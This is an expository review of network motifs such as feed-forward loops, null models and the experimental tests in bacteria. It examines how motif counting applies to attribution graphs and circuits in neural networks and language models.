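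None of these is a network motif in Milo's sense. Olah and colleagues didn't count how often each design occurs or compare the count with chance. Counting connections wouldn't help identify equivariance, because a layer of InceptionV1 has weights between nearly all of its neurons and those of the layer before. The wiring diagram looks the same whether or not the weights rotate. The pattern is in the sizes of the weights, and a person can see it only after working out which orientation each neuron detects. To test such a design statistically, researchers would need another comparison, such as how often it occurs in a network with random weights.

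Olah and colleagues thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, but they wanted a solid set of well-understood circuits first. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah also pointed out that the traditional study of motifs relies on very sparse graphs, and he asked whether trained networks offer anything similar. On a biologist's map, one gene either regulates another or doesn't, but between two layers of a trained network, almost every pair of neurons has some weight. Researchers therefore have to decide which weights are too small to matter before they can count motifs.

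### Feed-forward loops in language models

Attribution graphs are sparse enough, at least after pruning, that researchers can count the patterns in them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic identified a coherent feed-forward loop, one of the motifs in Alon's taxonomy, in how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which raise the probability of "Austin", and the Dallas features also raise that probability directly. The researchers reported that features often influence a target along several paths of different lengths. In a review that five organisations published in August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the same arrangement in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, with a path through Texas and direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

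These are observations of individual loops, with no estimate of how many to expect by chance. There is reason to expect many, because whatever a feature adds to the residual stream in layer 5 is still there in layers 10 and 20. Suppose X in layer 5 acts on Y in layer 10, and Y acts on Z in layer 20. X's output also reaches Z, so the graph will have a direct edge from X to Z unless X's output direction hardly overlaps with Z's input direction or pruning has removed the edge. In a cell, by contrast, evolution has to produce a separate binding site for X to act directly on Z.

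Coherence comes cheaply too. If a share q of all edges are excitatory and the signs are otherwise random, the probability that a loop is coherent is

$$P(\text{coherent}) = \frac{1 + (2q-1)^3}{2}$$

If signs were assigned at random, half of the loops would be coherent with equal numbers of excitatory and inhibitory edges, and 76% would be with 90% excitatory edges. A large majority of coherent loops therefore wouldn't by itself show that training favours them. Researchers could test whether it does by shuffling the signs in an attribution graph while keeping its wiring, much as Szilagyi and colleagues did for the worm.

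### What happens when edges can only run forward

In a random network of 100 nodes, where each pair is connected with probability 0.1, there are 161,700 ways to choose three nodes. Each trio has a one-in-a-thousand chance of forming a triangle, so the network has about 162 triangles. If the connections point in random directions, three quarters of the triangles are feed-forward loops and the rest are cycles, which gives about 121 feed-forward loops and 40 cycles. If the nodes are instead numbered from 1 to 100 and every connection runs from the lower number to the higher, all of the roughly 162 triangles are feed-forward loops. The increase comes from the ordering alone, even though no step selected for feed-forward loops.

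Swapping connections, as Alon's group did, removes part of this difference. In the ordered network, early nodes have mostly outgoing connections and late nodes mostly incoming ones. The swaps preserve those numbers, which makes cycles less likely in the swapped networks too. By a rough estimate, the swapped networks have around 140 loops and a dozen cycles, while the original has 162 loops and no cycles. In a network this small, the excess of loops is modest. With 1,000 nodes and the same density, the ordered network has about 166,000 loops, still more than a tenth above its swapped versions. The loop count varies much less between swapped versions, relative to its size, so the Z-score becomes very large.

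Layers therefore cause the same sort of problem in trained networks that distance caused in Artzy-Randrup's grid model of the worm, but this one is easier to fix because researchers know every node's layer exactly. The program can reject any swap that would create a backward connection. A stricter version swaps only connections that join the same two layers, which also preserves the number of connections between each pair of layers. In attribution graphs, a feature at one word can't influence features at earlier words, so the null model should preserve that order too.

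With the right null model, however, a three-node count contains surprisingly little information. Wegner (2014), in *Motif Conservation Laws for the Configuration Model*, showed that the counts of different patterns are tied together when every node keeps its numbers of incoming, outgoing and two-way connections. Consider all the two-step paths X → Y → Z. A node with I incoming and O outgoing connections is in the middle of I × O of them, so swapping can't change the total. Each path either stands alone as an open chain or sits inside a triangle:

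$$\sum_i I_i\,O_i = n_{\text{chain}} + n_{\text{loop}} + 3\,n_{\text{cycle}} + n_{\text{mixed}}$$

Here n_loop is the number of feed-forward loops, and n_mixed counts triangles that contain such a path and one two-way connection. If edges can only run forward, there are no cycles and no two-way connections, which leaves

$$n_{\text{chain}} + n_{\text{loop}} = \text{constant}$$

Each additional feed-forward loop therefore means exactly one fewer open chain. The two counts have the same standard deviation, and their Z-scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. Wegner's other equations relate the feed-forward loop count in the same way to the counts of two other patterns, one node acting on two others and two nodes acting on one.

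These four are the only connected three-node patterns that a forward-running network can contain, so a single number determines all four Z-scores. To compare networks of different sizes, researchers usually scale the vector of Z-scores to unit length. This gives every forward-running network the same three-node profile, except that all the signs may be reversed. The comparison therefore can't produce superfamilies like those of Milo and colleagues. Information that distinguishes layered networks has to come from larger patterns or from the signs or strengths of the edges. Four-node patterns allow more variation, since 24 of the 199 can occur in a forward-running network.

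Wegner's equation can also be used to check other people's counts. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where researchers generate and share attribution graphs, lists Michael J. Kenney's Circuit-Motifs, a tool that applies motif analysis to such graphs. In a run on 99 graphs, the average Z-scores were 25.7 for feed-forward loops, 19.8 for open chains, and about −15 to −17 for patterns with two-way connections. According to the accompanying description, the null model kept every node's number of connections and the forward direction of the edges.

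These results couldn't have come from such a null model. Two-way connections would be absent from both the real and the randomised graphs, so their Z-score would be undefined, and loops and chains couldn't both be more common than chance. The randomised graphs must therefore have contained backward connections. Some or all of the apparent excess of loops may come from the layers, and measuring how much would require a new run with a corrected shuffle.

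### Networks without triangles

A simple multilayer perceptron, in which each layer connects only to the next, can't have feed-forward loops, because one edge of the loop would have to skip a layer. In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020) looked for motifs in such networks. They trained small networks to sort artificial data into four classes. One data set had a tree-like structure, and the other consisted of independent clusters. The network in their 2019 preprint had layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons.

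Every neuron in such a network starts out connected to every neuron in the next layer, so there are no connections to swap. Zambra and colleagues therefore fitted a bell curve to the weights and discarded the majority, which were near zero. They ran standard motif software on the remaining strong connections, both before and after training.

Zambra and colleagues found that two four-node patterns had the highest Z-scores whichever way they set the starting weights. They matched these to the most common patterns in the protein networks that carry signals inside cells, and suggested that both kinds of network might process information with similar structures. A protein that becomes active once the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold does resemble an artificial neuron.

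With two of the three methods Zambra and colleagues used to set the starting weights, the same patterns already stood out before training. Networks set up with those two methods also learned faster, and Zambra and colleagues proposed that the early motifs help. But the methods differ in other ways that affect learning speed, so this is only a correlation across three cases. In the preprint, they say they can't tell how far the motifs arise from learning and how far from the starting weights. They also warn that the layered design might produce some of the motifs automatically.

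That warning deserves more weight than they gave it. They say only that the randomised networks follow the original's local properties. If the shuffle could swap a connection between layers 1 and 2 with one between layers 2 and 3, it would create one connection that skips a layer and another that stays within a layer. The randomised networks would lose their layers, and patterns that fit neatly into layers would look overrepresented in the original. Zambra and colleagues suggested starting a network with weights in which the supposedly useful motifs are rare, to see whether training produces them anyway. This experiment would be useful, but it would need a null model that keeps the layers.

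Three-node patterns would have been no use here even with the right shuffle, because in a network without triangles, Wegner's equations fix the count of every connected three-node pattern. Shao (2026), in *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations*, works through the same problem in a network with two kinds of node, which is mathematically like two neighbouring layers. A node with d connections is the centre of d(d − 1)/2 "fans", each made of the node and two of its neighbours. The total number of fans is the sum of these values, so no rewiring that preserves each node's number of connections can change it. The standard deviation of the count across rewired networks is therefore zero, and the Z-score is undefined.

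Shao's example is a network of 17 tourists and the 80 sights they rated, with 637 connections. A tourist is at the centre of 84.7% of the fans. The average tourist has about 37 connections and the average sight about 8, which is enough to predict 84%, so the result need not reflect how tourists behave. Shao had based an earlier manuscript on a similar contrast, but later withdrew the interpretation. The same mistake is easy to make with a neural network whose layers differ in width.

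### What a claim about a graph should declare

*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes rules for importing methods from network neuroscience, the study of brains as graphs. Its central idea is that researchers can build many graphs from the same transformer, so they should accompany each claim with a "contract" that states how they built theirs. The contract specifies which components serve as nodes and how effects between them, including negative ones, are converted into edges. It also specifies the prompts, the threshold for keeping an edge, the null model and the behaviour the graph is supposed to predict. The null model should preserve the architecture, connection density, each node's number of connections and layer order.

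The pruning threshold can change a graph drastically. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) used a graph of 1,182 features for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a different feature dictionary and pruned harder, which left 42 features for the same prompt. The larger graph has about 275 million sets of three features, and the smaller one has 11,480. In the second paper, changing only the pruning setting reduced typical graphs from about 585 features to between 40 and 80. Pruning may also favour loops, because it keeps the features with the most influence on the output, and a feature that acts through two reinforcing paths tends to have more influence than one with a single path.

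The nodes are also not independent of one another. Birardi and Paulo sorted 458 of their 1,182 features into eight groups with labels such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)", or about 57 features per group. If three groups of that size were fully connected in the right directions, a single loop between three concepts would be counted as about 185,000 feed-forward loops. Konagurthu and Lesk had earlier made the same complaint about hubs in yeast. Counting groups instead of features would reduce the problem, but the result would then depend on how someone chose the groups.

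*A Path Already Walked* proposes computing a motif profile, a list of motif Z-scores, for each of many fine-tuned models and checking whether models that behave similarly have similar profiles. The claim that they do fails if the profiles "collapse under calibrated nulls", but the paper doesn't say how much similarity would count as a collapse. For three-node patterns, Wegner's equations already show that the normalised profiles are identical up to sign, whatever the models do, under a null model that preserves the layers and each node's number of connections. The test is therefore only worth running with larger patterns or with signed or weighted edges.

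*A Path Already Walked* proposes tests on transformers but reports no results. It recommends starting with something narrower than motifs. Attention heads would be the nodes, and the strength of an edge would be the measured effect that intervening on one head has on another. Researchers would fix the graph's density before measuring anything else, then test whether its structure predicts the results of held-out interventions. The claim fails if the structure adds no predictive power to a simple count of components.

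Controls that match layers are already practical. To test whether their groups of features cause the model's answers, Birardi and Paulo compared them with random sets that had the same number of features in each layer. Intervening on the labelled groups redirected the model to the intended state capital in 72.8% of 2,450 cases, compared with 0.7% for the random sets. The experiment tested the groups' effects and didn't count motifs, but a motif study could match layers in the same way.

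By August 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and Patel and colleagues later annotated 1,000 graphs automatically. But each graph covers a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues describe such graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. A motif that is common in one graph may therefore reflect the prompt, and counts across 99 graphs of 99 different prompts mix differences between prompts with whatever is constant in the model.

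Some recent work that treats trained networks as graphs avoids the problem of layer order by using other kinds of edge. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin connect features within a single layer of Gemma 3 if they tend to be active together across a million tokens. They use tools from brain research to look for properties such as communities and hubs. These edges have no direction, so the graphs can't contain feed-forward loops. Two features may also be active together without either affecting the other.

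Recurrent networks are more like the worm's nervous system because they can contain cycles and two-way connections, so any three-node pattern can occur in them. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) counts all 16 ways to wire three nodes, including the three that leave a node unconnected. It then trains a second, small network to predict each recurrent network's performance from these counts. For comparison, it also predicts performance from simpler measures, such as the number of connections or cycles, and from the complete wiring. This method tests whether pattern counts help predict performance rather than whether a pattern is more common than chance, so it doesn't require a shuffled network.

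## Models and experiments on single patterns

Counting can show that a pattern is unusually common, but not what it does. To find out, biologists used a few equations to predict how single motifs should behave, then tested the predictions by measuring living bacteria. Several predictions held up. But making them required more information than a diagram of the arrows provides, and critics soon showed how much that information matters.

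### A filter for brief signals

In one type of coherent feed-forward loop, all three effects are activating. The transcription factor X becomes active as soon as a signal arrives, and active X switches on production of the protein Y. If the gene Z has an AND gate, the cell makes Z only while X is active and the level of Y is above a threshold K.

The level of Y can't jump. The cell makes Y at a constant rate β and loses a fraction α of it per unit of time, because proteins break down and growing cells dilute them. So

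$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \beta - \alpha Y, \qquad Y(t) = Y_{st}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha t}\right), \qquad Y_{st} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

where Yst is the steady level at which production and loss balance. Production of Z starts at the time T when Y reaches K. Setting Y(T) = K and solving gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{1 - K/Y_{st}}\right]$$

With α = 1 per hour and K at half of Yst, T is ln 2 hours, or about 42 minutes. During a 30-minute signal, Y climbs to only 39% of Yst, and the cell makes no Z at all. During a one-hour signal, it makes Z for the last 18 minutes. When the signal ends, X becomes inactive and production of Z stops at once, because the gate needs both inputs. (The Z already made takes longer to disappear.)

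The delay is therefore one-sided, which neither of the loop's two paths could achieve alone. The direct edge from X to Z would produce no delay, while the chain from X through Y to Z would produce one at both the start and the end of the signal, since Y would stay above its threshold for a while after the signal stopped. Biologists call this behaviour a sign-sensitive delay and the loop a persistence detector. With suitable parameters, the loop's output approximates the log-likelihood ratio, which a statistician would compute to decide whether a signal is persistent or transient.

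The filter can let short signals through if they arrive close together. If a second 30-minute signal starts ten minutes after the first ends, Y starts at 33% of Yst instead of zero. It crosses the threshold K after 17 minutes, and the cell makes Z for the remaining 13. The delay also depends heavily on K. It is 13 minutes if K is 20% of Yst and 2.3 hours if K is 90%. If K is above Yst, the cell never makes Z.

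Now replace the AND gate with an OR gate and leave every arrow as it was. X alone is enough to switch on Z, so production starts immediately. When the signal ends, Y decays from its steady level, and production continues until Y falls below K, which takes

$$T_{\text{off}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{Y_{st}}{K}\right)$$

With the same numbers as before, the delay is again 42 minutes, but the circuit now bridges short gaps in a signal instead of filtering out short bursts. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter of the biocircuits online course, lists the on-delay and the off-delay as separate design principles, although the network map looks the same for both.

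### Tests in living bacteria

The arabinose system of *E. coli* contains a feedforward loop with AND logic, in which CRP is X, AraC is Y, and the genes for digesting arabinose are Z. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, used fluorescent proteins to follow these genes after steps up and down in cAMP, which activates CRP. They compared them with the lactose genes, which CRP also activates, but without a loop because CRP doesn't regulate LacI. The arabinose genes responded about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes after a step up, but not after a step down. Stray pulses of cAMP also last about 20 minutes when the bacterium moves between growth conditions, so a filter with this delay would be useful to it.

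The experiment is a good test of the asymmetry, which the model predicts for any threshold below Yst, but a weak test of the formula for T. If cells double every hour, a 20-minute delay corresponds to a K of about 21% of Yst, and a different K would have fit a different delay. AraC also represses its own gene, so its level should rise faster than the formula assumes.

The test of the OR version is more convincing because it includes cells with a broken loop. The bacterium swims with flagella, and two activators, FlhDC and FliA, control some of the genes for building them. FlhDC also activates the gene for FliA. The two activators' effects on the flagella genes add up, so either produces some output without the other. Kalir, Mangan and Alon (2005), in *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression*, measured this system in the same way. The genes came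 on without a delay and stayed on for about an hour after the FlhDC signal stopped, roughly the time a cell takes to build a flagellum. In cells without FliA, where the loop is broken, the genes shut off immediately.

Negative autoregulation, in which a transcription factor represses its own gene, is simpler still. More than 40% of the known transcription factors in *E. coli* do this. Rosenfeld, Elowitz and Alon (2002), in *Negative Autoregulation Speeds the Response Times of Transcription Networks*, compared two ways for a cell to reach the same steady level of a protein. With constant production, the level follows the curve given above for Y. If only dilution removes the protein, it reaches half of its steady level after one cell cycle. The alternative is to start with much faster production and let the protein shut it down as it accumulates. When repression is strong, production is roughly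 proportional to 1/x, where x is the protein's level. The equation then becomes a simple one for x², and its solution is

$$\frac{x(t)}{x_{st}} = \sqrt{1 - e^{-2\alpha t}}$$

This reaches one half after 0.21 cell cycles, so the response is about five times faster. A cell could also speed up the response by constantly breaking the protein down, but it would then have to keep using resources to replace it.

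Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic circuits. In the unregulated circuit, a repressor called TetR kept a gene for a fluorescent protein off until they added aTc, a chemical that disables TetR. Fluorescence then took one cell cycle to reach half of its maximum. In the other circuit, TetR was fluorescent and repressed its own gene. To start this circuit from a low level of active repressor, they used aTc, which binds TetR extremely tightly. As the cells made more TetR, it used up the aTc, and after that new TetR could repress its gene. The measured rise took 0.2 cell cycles. While aTc was still plentiful and prevented the feedback, the same circuit took a full cell cycle. They predicted the curve without fitting any parameters, although the measured curve rose even faster towards the end.

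The most common incoherent feed-forward loop produces a similar speed-up. X activates both Z and Y, and Y represses Z. The cell makes Z at full rate at first and cuts back once Y has accumulated. If Y represses Z completely, Z rises and falls in a pulse, which another laboratory had already produced in *E. coli* with a synthetic loop. If the repression is partial, Z overshoots and then settles, so it reaches half its steady level early.

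Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues tested this on the bacterium's galactose genes in *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System* (2006). CRP activates these genes and the gene for GalS, which represses the galactose genes. The cells grew on a little glucose and plenty of another sugar, mannose, and the galactose genes switched on when the glucose ran out. The researchers took readings about every three minutes.

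| System | Loop | Time to half of steady level (cell generations) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal galactose genes | Intact | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
| Galactose genes with D-fucose, which inactivates GalS | Disrupted | More than 1 |
| Galactose genes without the main repressor binding site | Disrupted | About 1 |
| Lactose genes | None | More than 1 |

Deleting the GalS binding site also removed the influence of a second repressor, GalR, which uses the same site and has a larger effect on the galactose genes. GalR isn't part of the loop, since nothing seems to regulate it. A cleaner test would leave both repressors working and make GalS production independent of CRP. Mangan and colleagues discuss this design but didn't build it. GalR is unlikely to explain the result, though, because a repressor at a constant level should lower the output without speeding it up.

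These experiments are the best evidence that a small pattern can have a function of its own inside a cell. The galactose loop is surrounded by several other interactions, including feedback through the galactose supply, and still behaved as a three-gene model predicted. But Alon's group ran all the tests on natural loops and used only *E. coli*, which may be an easy case.

### Same arrows, opposite behaviour

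Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, challenged the idea that a motif has a characteristic behaviour. They studied the bi-fan, in which two regulators control the same two targets. In a database of yeast genes, they found bi-fans with several combinations of activation and repression. They modelled five variants, using about 30 differential equations to describe how regulators bind to DNA and how the cell makes RNA and protein. They tested the models with steady inputs, hour-long pulses to both regulators at once, and pulses to one regulator after the other.

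With steady inputs and the same rate constants, one variant with both activating and inhibiting arrows passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. Two other variants had the same arrows, all activating, but one acted as an AND gate and the other as an OR gate. The size, steepness and timing of the responses to pulses also varied widely. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour and that an inventory of motifs is not enough to predict what a network does.

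The difference between AND and OR was an assumption of the models. One version required both regulators to bind before the cell would read the gene, and the other didn't. This doesn't weaken the criticism, because both versions are biologically possible and a map of arrows looks the same for both. But it does show that Ingram and colleagues disagree little with the experimenters, who studied two coherent loops with the same arrows and found that one delayed its response when the signal started and the other when it stopped. Neither side can predict a function from arrows alone. Alon's group based its predictions on arrows, signs and gates, and the two sides disagree about how often those are enough.

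In the simulations in *Robustness in Gene Circuits*, by Dunlop and Wall (2005), some versions of the feed-forward loop always gave the same type of response, while for others the type depended on the rates and thresholds chosen. Each of the loop's three interactions could be activating or repressing, and the signal could strengthen it, block it or leave it alone, which gives 2³ × 3³ = 216 versions. Dunlop and Wall simulated each version with many combinations of rates and thresholds and sorted 16,848 response curves into 15 types. For example, when X activates Y, X and Y both repress Z, and the signal strengthens all three interactions, every choice of parameters gives the same type of response. If the signal instead blocks the direct interaction between X and Z, 41% of the choices give that type and 51% give another. Dunlop and Wall show results for 12 versions with these signs, of which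 seven each gave only one type.

Even a loop with known signs and a known gate can have more than one use. The incoherent loop can make pulses and speed up responses, and Kaplan, Bren and colleagues (2008) showed in *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes* that it can also make a gene's output rise and then fall as the input gets stronger. This describes how the output depends on the strength of the signal, not how it changes over time.

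Different patterns can also produce the same behaviour. Negative autoregulation and the incoherent loop both speed up a response, so a fast response doesn't reveal which of them a cell uses. Payne and Wagner studied this more generally in 2015 with models of three-gene circuits in which each gene is either on or off. They defined a function by the final state that a circuit reaches from a given initial state. *Form and function in gene regulatory networks* (Ahnert and Fink, 2016) summarises two findings from this work. A circuit's wiring doesn't strongly determine how many such functions it can perform, and circuits with different wiring can perform the same function. The second finding is an example of degeneracy, in which structurally different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Neuroscientists have also found degeneracy in nerve circuits.

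### Loops that share their parts

Modeling three genes alone also means assuming that the rest of the cell can be left out. In a slightly revised version of Alon's map of *E. coli*, 41 of the 42 feed-forward loops share a gene or a connection with another loop, and they form six clusters. Of the 209 bi-fans, 208 fall into two clusters. When the two kinds of pattern are drawn together, nearly all of them merge into one connected piece. Removing all 250 connections in this piece breaks the network into 29 small fragments, while removing 250 connections at random leaves a large connected core.

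Feed-forward loops can cluster even in networks where they are rare. *Enrichment and aggregation of topological motifs are independent organizational principles* (2011) compared yeast's gene regulation network with a second network, in which proteins modify other proteins. The loops were significantly more common than expected by chance in the first network and significantly rarer in the second, but they were strongly clustered in both.

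Networks also differ in which nodes their overlapping feed-forward loops share. Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018), in *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, sorted pairs of overlapping loops into 12 types by the nodes they share. In the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast, two types made up 80 to 90% of the pairs. In one, the loops share only the master regulator at the top. In the other, they share both regulators but have different targets. In the worm's nervous system, 58% of the pairs belonged to two other types, in which one neuron receives signals from all or most of the others. The same three-node loop thus spreads one signal widely in the bacterium and helps bring many signals together in the worm.

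A motif can keep its function when it overlaps with others. When the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* starves, it turns into a spore by switching on hundreds of genes in waves. The network that controls this process consists of linked coherent and incoherent loops. Analyzing the loops one at a time predicts a pulse from one group of genes, then a pulse from a second group, and finally the activation of a third, which matches the order seen in the cell. Extra targets for the same two regulators can also help, since targets with different thresholds switch on at different times.

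But simulations suggest that this gets harder as the task becomes more complicated. Gorochowski and colleagues describe a study by Burda and colleagues, who evolved gene networks on a computer to perform set tasks. Motifs appeared for both simple and more complex tasks. Each motif had its own function when the task was simple, but for more complex tasks the motifs' roles made sense only as parts of the whole network. In 2022 Adler and Medzhitov analysed hypermotifs, larger circuits made by joining motifs, and found that they can have dynamic properties that the separate motifs lack.

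Connecting a circuit to something else can also change it physically. A transcription factor bound to one stretch of DNA can't bind another, so each additional target leaves less of it free. Engineers call this backward influence retroactivity. It was a practical concern in the galactose experiment, because the fluorescent reporters added about ten extra copies of the galactose control region to each cell. If a regulator is scarce, adding reporters to measure a motif could change the motif's behaviour. A cell has only about ten active copies of LacI, for example, and a similar number of extra lactose control regions are known to weaken LacI's effect measurably. GalS seems to work at more than 100 copies, so Mangan and colleagues expected ten extra binding sites to make little difference.

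### What wiring alone can settle

Some properties of a pattern do follow from its wiring diagram. Prill, Iglesias and Levchenko (2005), in *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization*, calculated how likely each three- and four-node pattern is to return smoothly to its resting state after a small disturbance. Patterns without feedback always do, whatever the signs and strengths of their connections. The probability is about 0.4 for patterns with one two-node feedback loop and below 0.2 for most patterns with more or longer loops. In five biological networks, the stable patterns were also more common.

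Prill and colleagues suggest that a need for stability shaped these networks. The correlation is real, but Stivala and Lomi's results for *E. coli* suggest that cycles can be rare without selection against instability.

Ahnert and Fink replied to the sceptics by changing what "function" means. Like Payne and Wagner, they used genes that are either on or off and update together according to fixed rules. The genes in a feed-forward loop have two, one and zero inputs, which allows 16 × 4 × 2 = 128 sets of rules. With every one of these sets, the loop ends up in a single final state wherever it starts. A three-node feedback loop has 64 possible sets of rules. Depending on the set, it may have several separate outcomes, including cycles that repeat every two, three or six steps. To measure how divided a circuit's possible outcomes are, Ahnert and Fink used the basin entropy,

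$$S = -\sum_i s_i \ln s_i$$

where sᵢ is the share of starting states that lead to outcome i. For the feed-forward loop, S is always zero. For the feedback loop, it averages 0.364.

The presence of feedback and feed-forward loops predicted this entropy and the variety of cycle lengths well across all 104 ways of wiring three genes, including those with self-regulation. Ahnert and Fink also compared the 13 standard three-node patterns with motif profiles from four biological networks. Changes in entropy from one pattern to the next had a correlation of −0.79 with changes in the Z-score. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison uses the same model values for four networks from a single superfamily.

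Ahnert and Fink show that wiring limits the kinds of long-term behaviour a circuit can have, but this doesn't refute Ingram and colleagues' criticism. This definition of function treats a feed-forward loop with an AND gate and one with an OR gate as identical, because both have a basin entropy of zero, even though the first filters out bursts and the second bridges gaps.

The philosophers Arnon Levy and William Bechtel gave a more general defence in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013). They argued that leaving out what the parts are made of can improve an explanation if the behaviour depends on how the parts are organised. The derivation of the persistence detector is a good example. It never mentions CRP or arabinose and would work for any three components with the right signs, gate and rates. Adding the molecular structure of AraC would not improve it. But the derivation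 has to include the gate, which most maps leave out, so Levy and Bechtel's argument for ignoring chemistry does not justify a diagram that shows only arrows.

### From delays to forward passes

An interpretability researcher who finds a feed-forward loop in a language model therefore needs the same additional information, but much of it is easier to get than in a cell. The weights and their signs are known, and the gates depend on the weights and each neuron's threshold. For example, a neuron with two binary (0 or 1) inputs, each with a weight of 1, is an AND gate if its threshold is 1.5 and an OR gate if its threshold is 0.5. Counting motifs would not distinguish these two cases, because the edges and their signs are the same.

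Attribution graphs don't settle the matter either, because they show how much each input contributed on one prompt but not whether the target would have become active with only one of the inputs. In the loop from Dallas to Austin, the final effects on "Austin" roughly add up in the residual stream, which resembles the flagella genes more than the arabinose genes. To identify a gate further inside the model, researchers could measure the target with both paths working, with each one alone and with neither. An AND gate should respond only when both paths work, and an OR gate should respond about equally whenever at least one does.

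Even with the signs and the gate established, the biological function may not carry over. The persistence detector works because Y takes time to accumulate while X's direct effect is fast. A forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces the next token, has no equivalent delay because the model computes each layer once. If X is in layer 5, Y in layer 10 and Z in layer 20, then Z receives the contributions of X and Y together, however many steps each path took. X can't switch off halfway through, so there is no short pulse to filter out and no gap to bridge. The speed-up from an incoherent loop disappears for the same reason. Negative autoregulation is impossible, since no component can affect its own input within the pass.

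The way the output depends on the strength of the input can carry over to neural networks. Let Y = max(0, X − 1) and Z = max(0, X − 2Y), which is an incoherent loop made of simple artificial neurons. Z rises until X reaches 1 and falls back to zero when X reaches 2, so it responds only to moderate values of X. Kaplan and colleagues described this kind of behaviour in genes, and it requires no delay. If Y excites Z instead, the loop just makes the response steeper once X is above 1. The general results on stability and basin entropy also apply, but they don't help distinguish circuits. A forward pass contains no feedback, so every pattern in it gets the best possible stability score and an entropy of zero.

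A transformer is easier to study in parts than a cell in one respect. Reading a feature from the residual stream doesn't use it up, so adding a downstream neuron doesn't change the upstream ones. Interpretability researchers therefore don't have to deal with retroactivity within a forward pass, though they still have to deal with overlapping loops.

Delays become possible again when a computation extends over several steps. In a recurrent network, a unit can keep part of its activity from one step to the next and build up much as Y does. In a transformer, the sequence of tokens can play the role of time. An attention head could average a feature over the latest 20 tokens, and a later neuron could require both a high average and the feature's presence at the current token. With a threshold of one half, that neuron would stay inactive until the feature had been present for ten tokens in a row,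 and would switch off as soon as the feature disappeared. This would be a true persistence detector, but to recognise it, a researcher would need both a graph that tracks token positions and tests with short and long runs of the feature.

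## Evidence from evolution and from training

The feed-forward loop in the arabinose system filters out brief signals, but this doesn't show that the bacterium has the loop for that reason. Natural selection may have favoured such loops for what they do. Alternatively, ordinary mutation may create many loops, and some of them may have become useful later. Biologists have to use living species and simulations to infer which happened, whereas interpretability researchers can train a network again and watch its circuits form.

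### The same circuit from unrelated genes

If evolution had copied a few ancestral loops many times, a large number of loops would be poor evidence that loops are useful. Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, tested this possibility by sorting circuits into families. They treated two circuits as related if the genes in every matching position were similar enough to be copies of one ancestral gene. For n circuits that fall into C families, their index of common ancestry is

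$$A = 1 - \frac{C}{n}$$

The index is zero if every circuit arose separately and close to one if they all share an ancestor.

In *E. coli*, A was zero for both the feed-forward loops and the bi-fans. In yeast, 43 of the 48 feed-forward loops had clearly independent origins. The 542 yeast bi-fans had an A of 0.197, but yeast has so many duplicated genes that chance alone would give 0.135 ± 0.070. Conant and Wagner concluded that evolution had produced the same circuits repeatedly, which they took as a strong case for optimal design.

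Their result rules out the copying of whole circuits as the main source of motifs. It doesn't rule out mutation, because a mutation process that tends to create loops would also create them from unrelated genes.

In *Motifs emerge from function in model gene regulatory networks*, Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues (2011) tested whether selecting for a function alone could produce motifs. A program randomly mutated model networks of 16 genes and mostly kept those that came close to a required behaviour, without rewarding any wiring pattern. The researchers then removed each interaction in turn to find the ones the behaviour depended on. They counted the patterns among these essential interactions and compared the counts with those in versions of the networks whose interactions had been swapped.

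| Required behaviour | Pattern | Average count per network | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steady states | Two genes that repress each other and activate themselves | 0.7 | 0.002 |
| Four steady states | Same pair | 3.0 | 0.002 |
| Eight-step cycle | Bi-fan | 2.3 | 0.003 |
| Eight-step cycle | Four-node feedback loop (the more common of two types) | 6.7 | 0.17 |

The pair works as a switch, which a network needs to choose between steady states. In a cycle, the genes that have just turned on must turn off the ones they replace, and all the cycle motifs include at least one repressing interaction. Networks built for one behaviour contained none of the motifs found in networks built for the other.

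So a required function can be enough to produce motifs. But the feed-forward loop was not prominent in either set of networks, perhaps because neither task involves filtering a signal. The program also sampled working networks instead of simulating a realistic evolutionary history. Its results show that most networks with a given function contain certain patterns, but real evolution might produce the same patterns for other reasons.

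### Loops as a by-product

Gene duplication can create a feed-forward loop. Suppose X regulates both itself and Z, and a mutation copies X. The two copies now regulate each other, and both regulate Z. If one copy stops regulating the other, the three genes form a feed-forward loop. *Convergent Evolutionary Paths in Biological and Technological Networks* illustrates how three common motifs can arise from repeated duplications and the addition or deletion of links. Gorochowski and colleagues point out that once a motif exists, duplicating any of its genes makes another motif of the same type that overlaps with the first. That would help explain why loops cluster.

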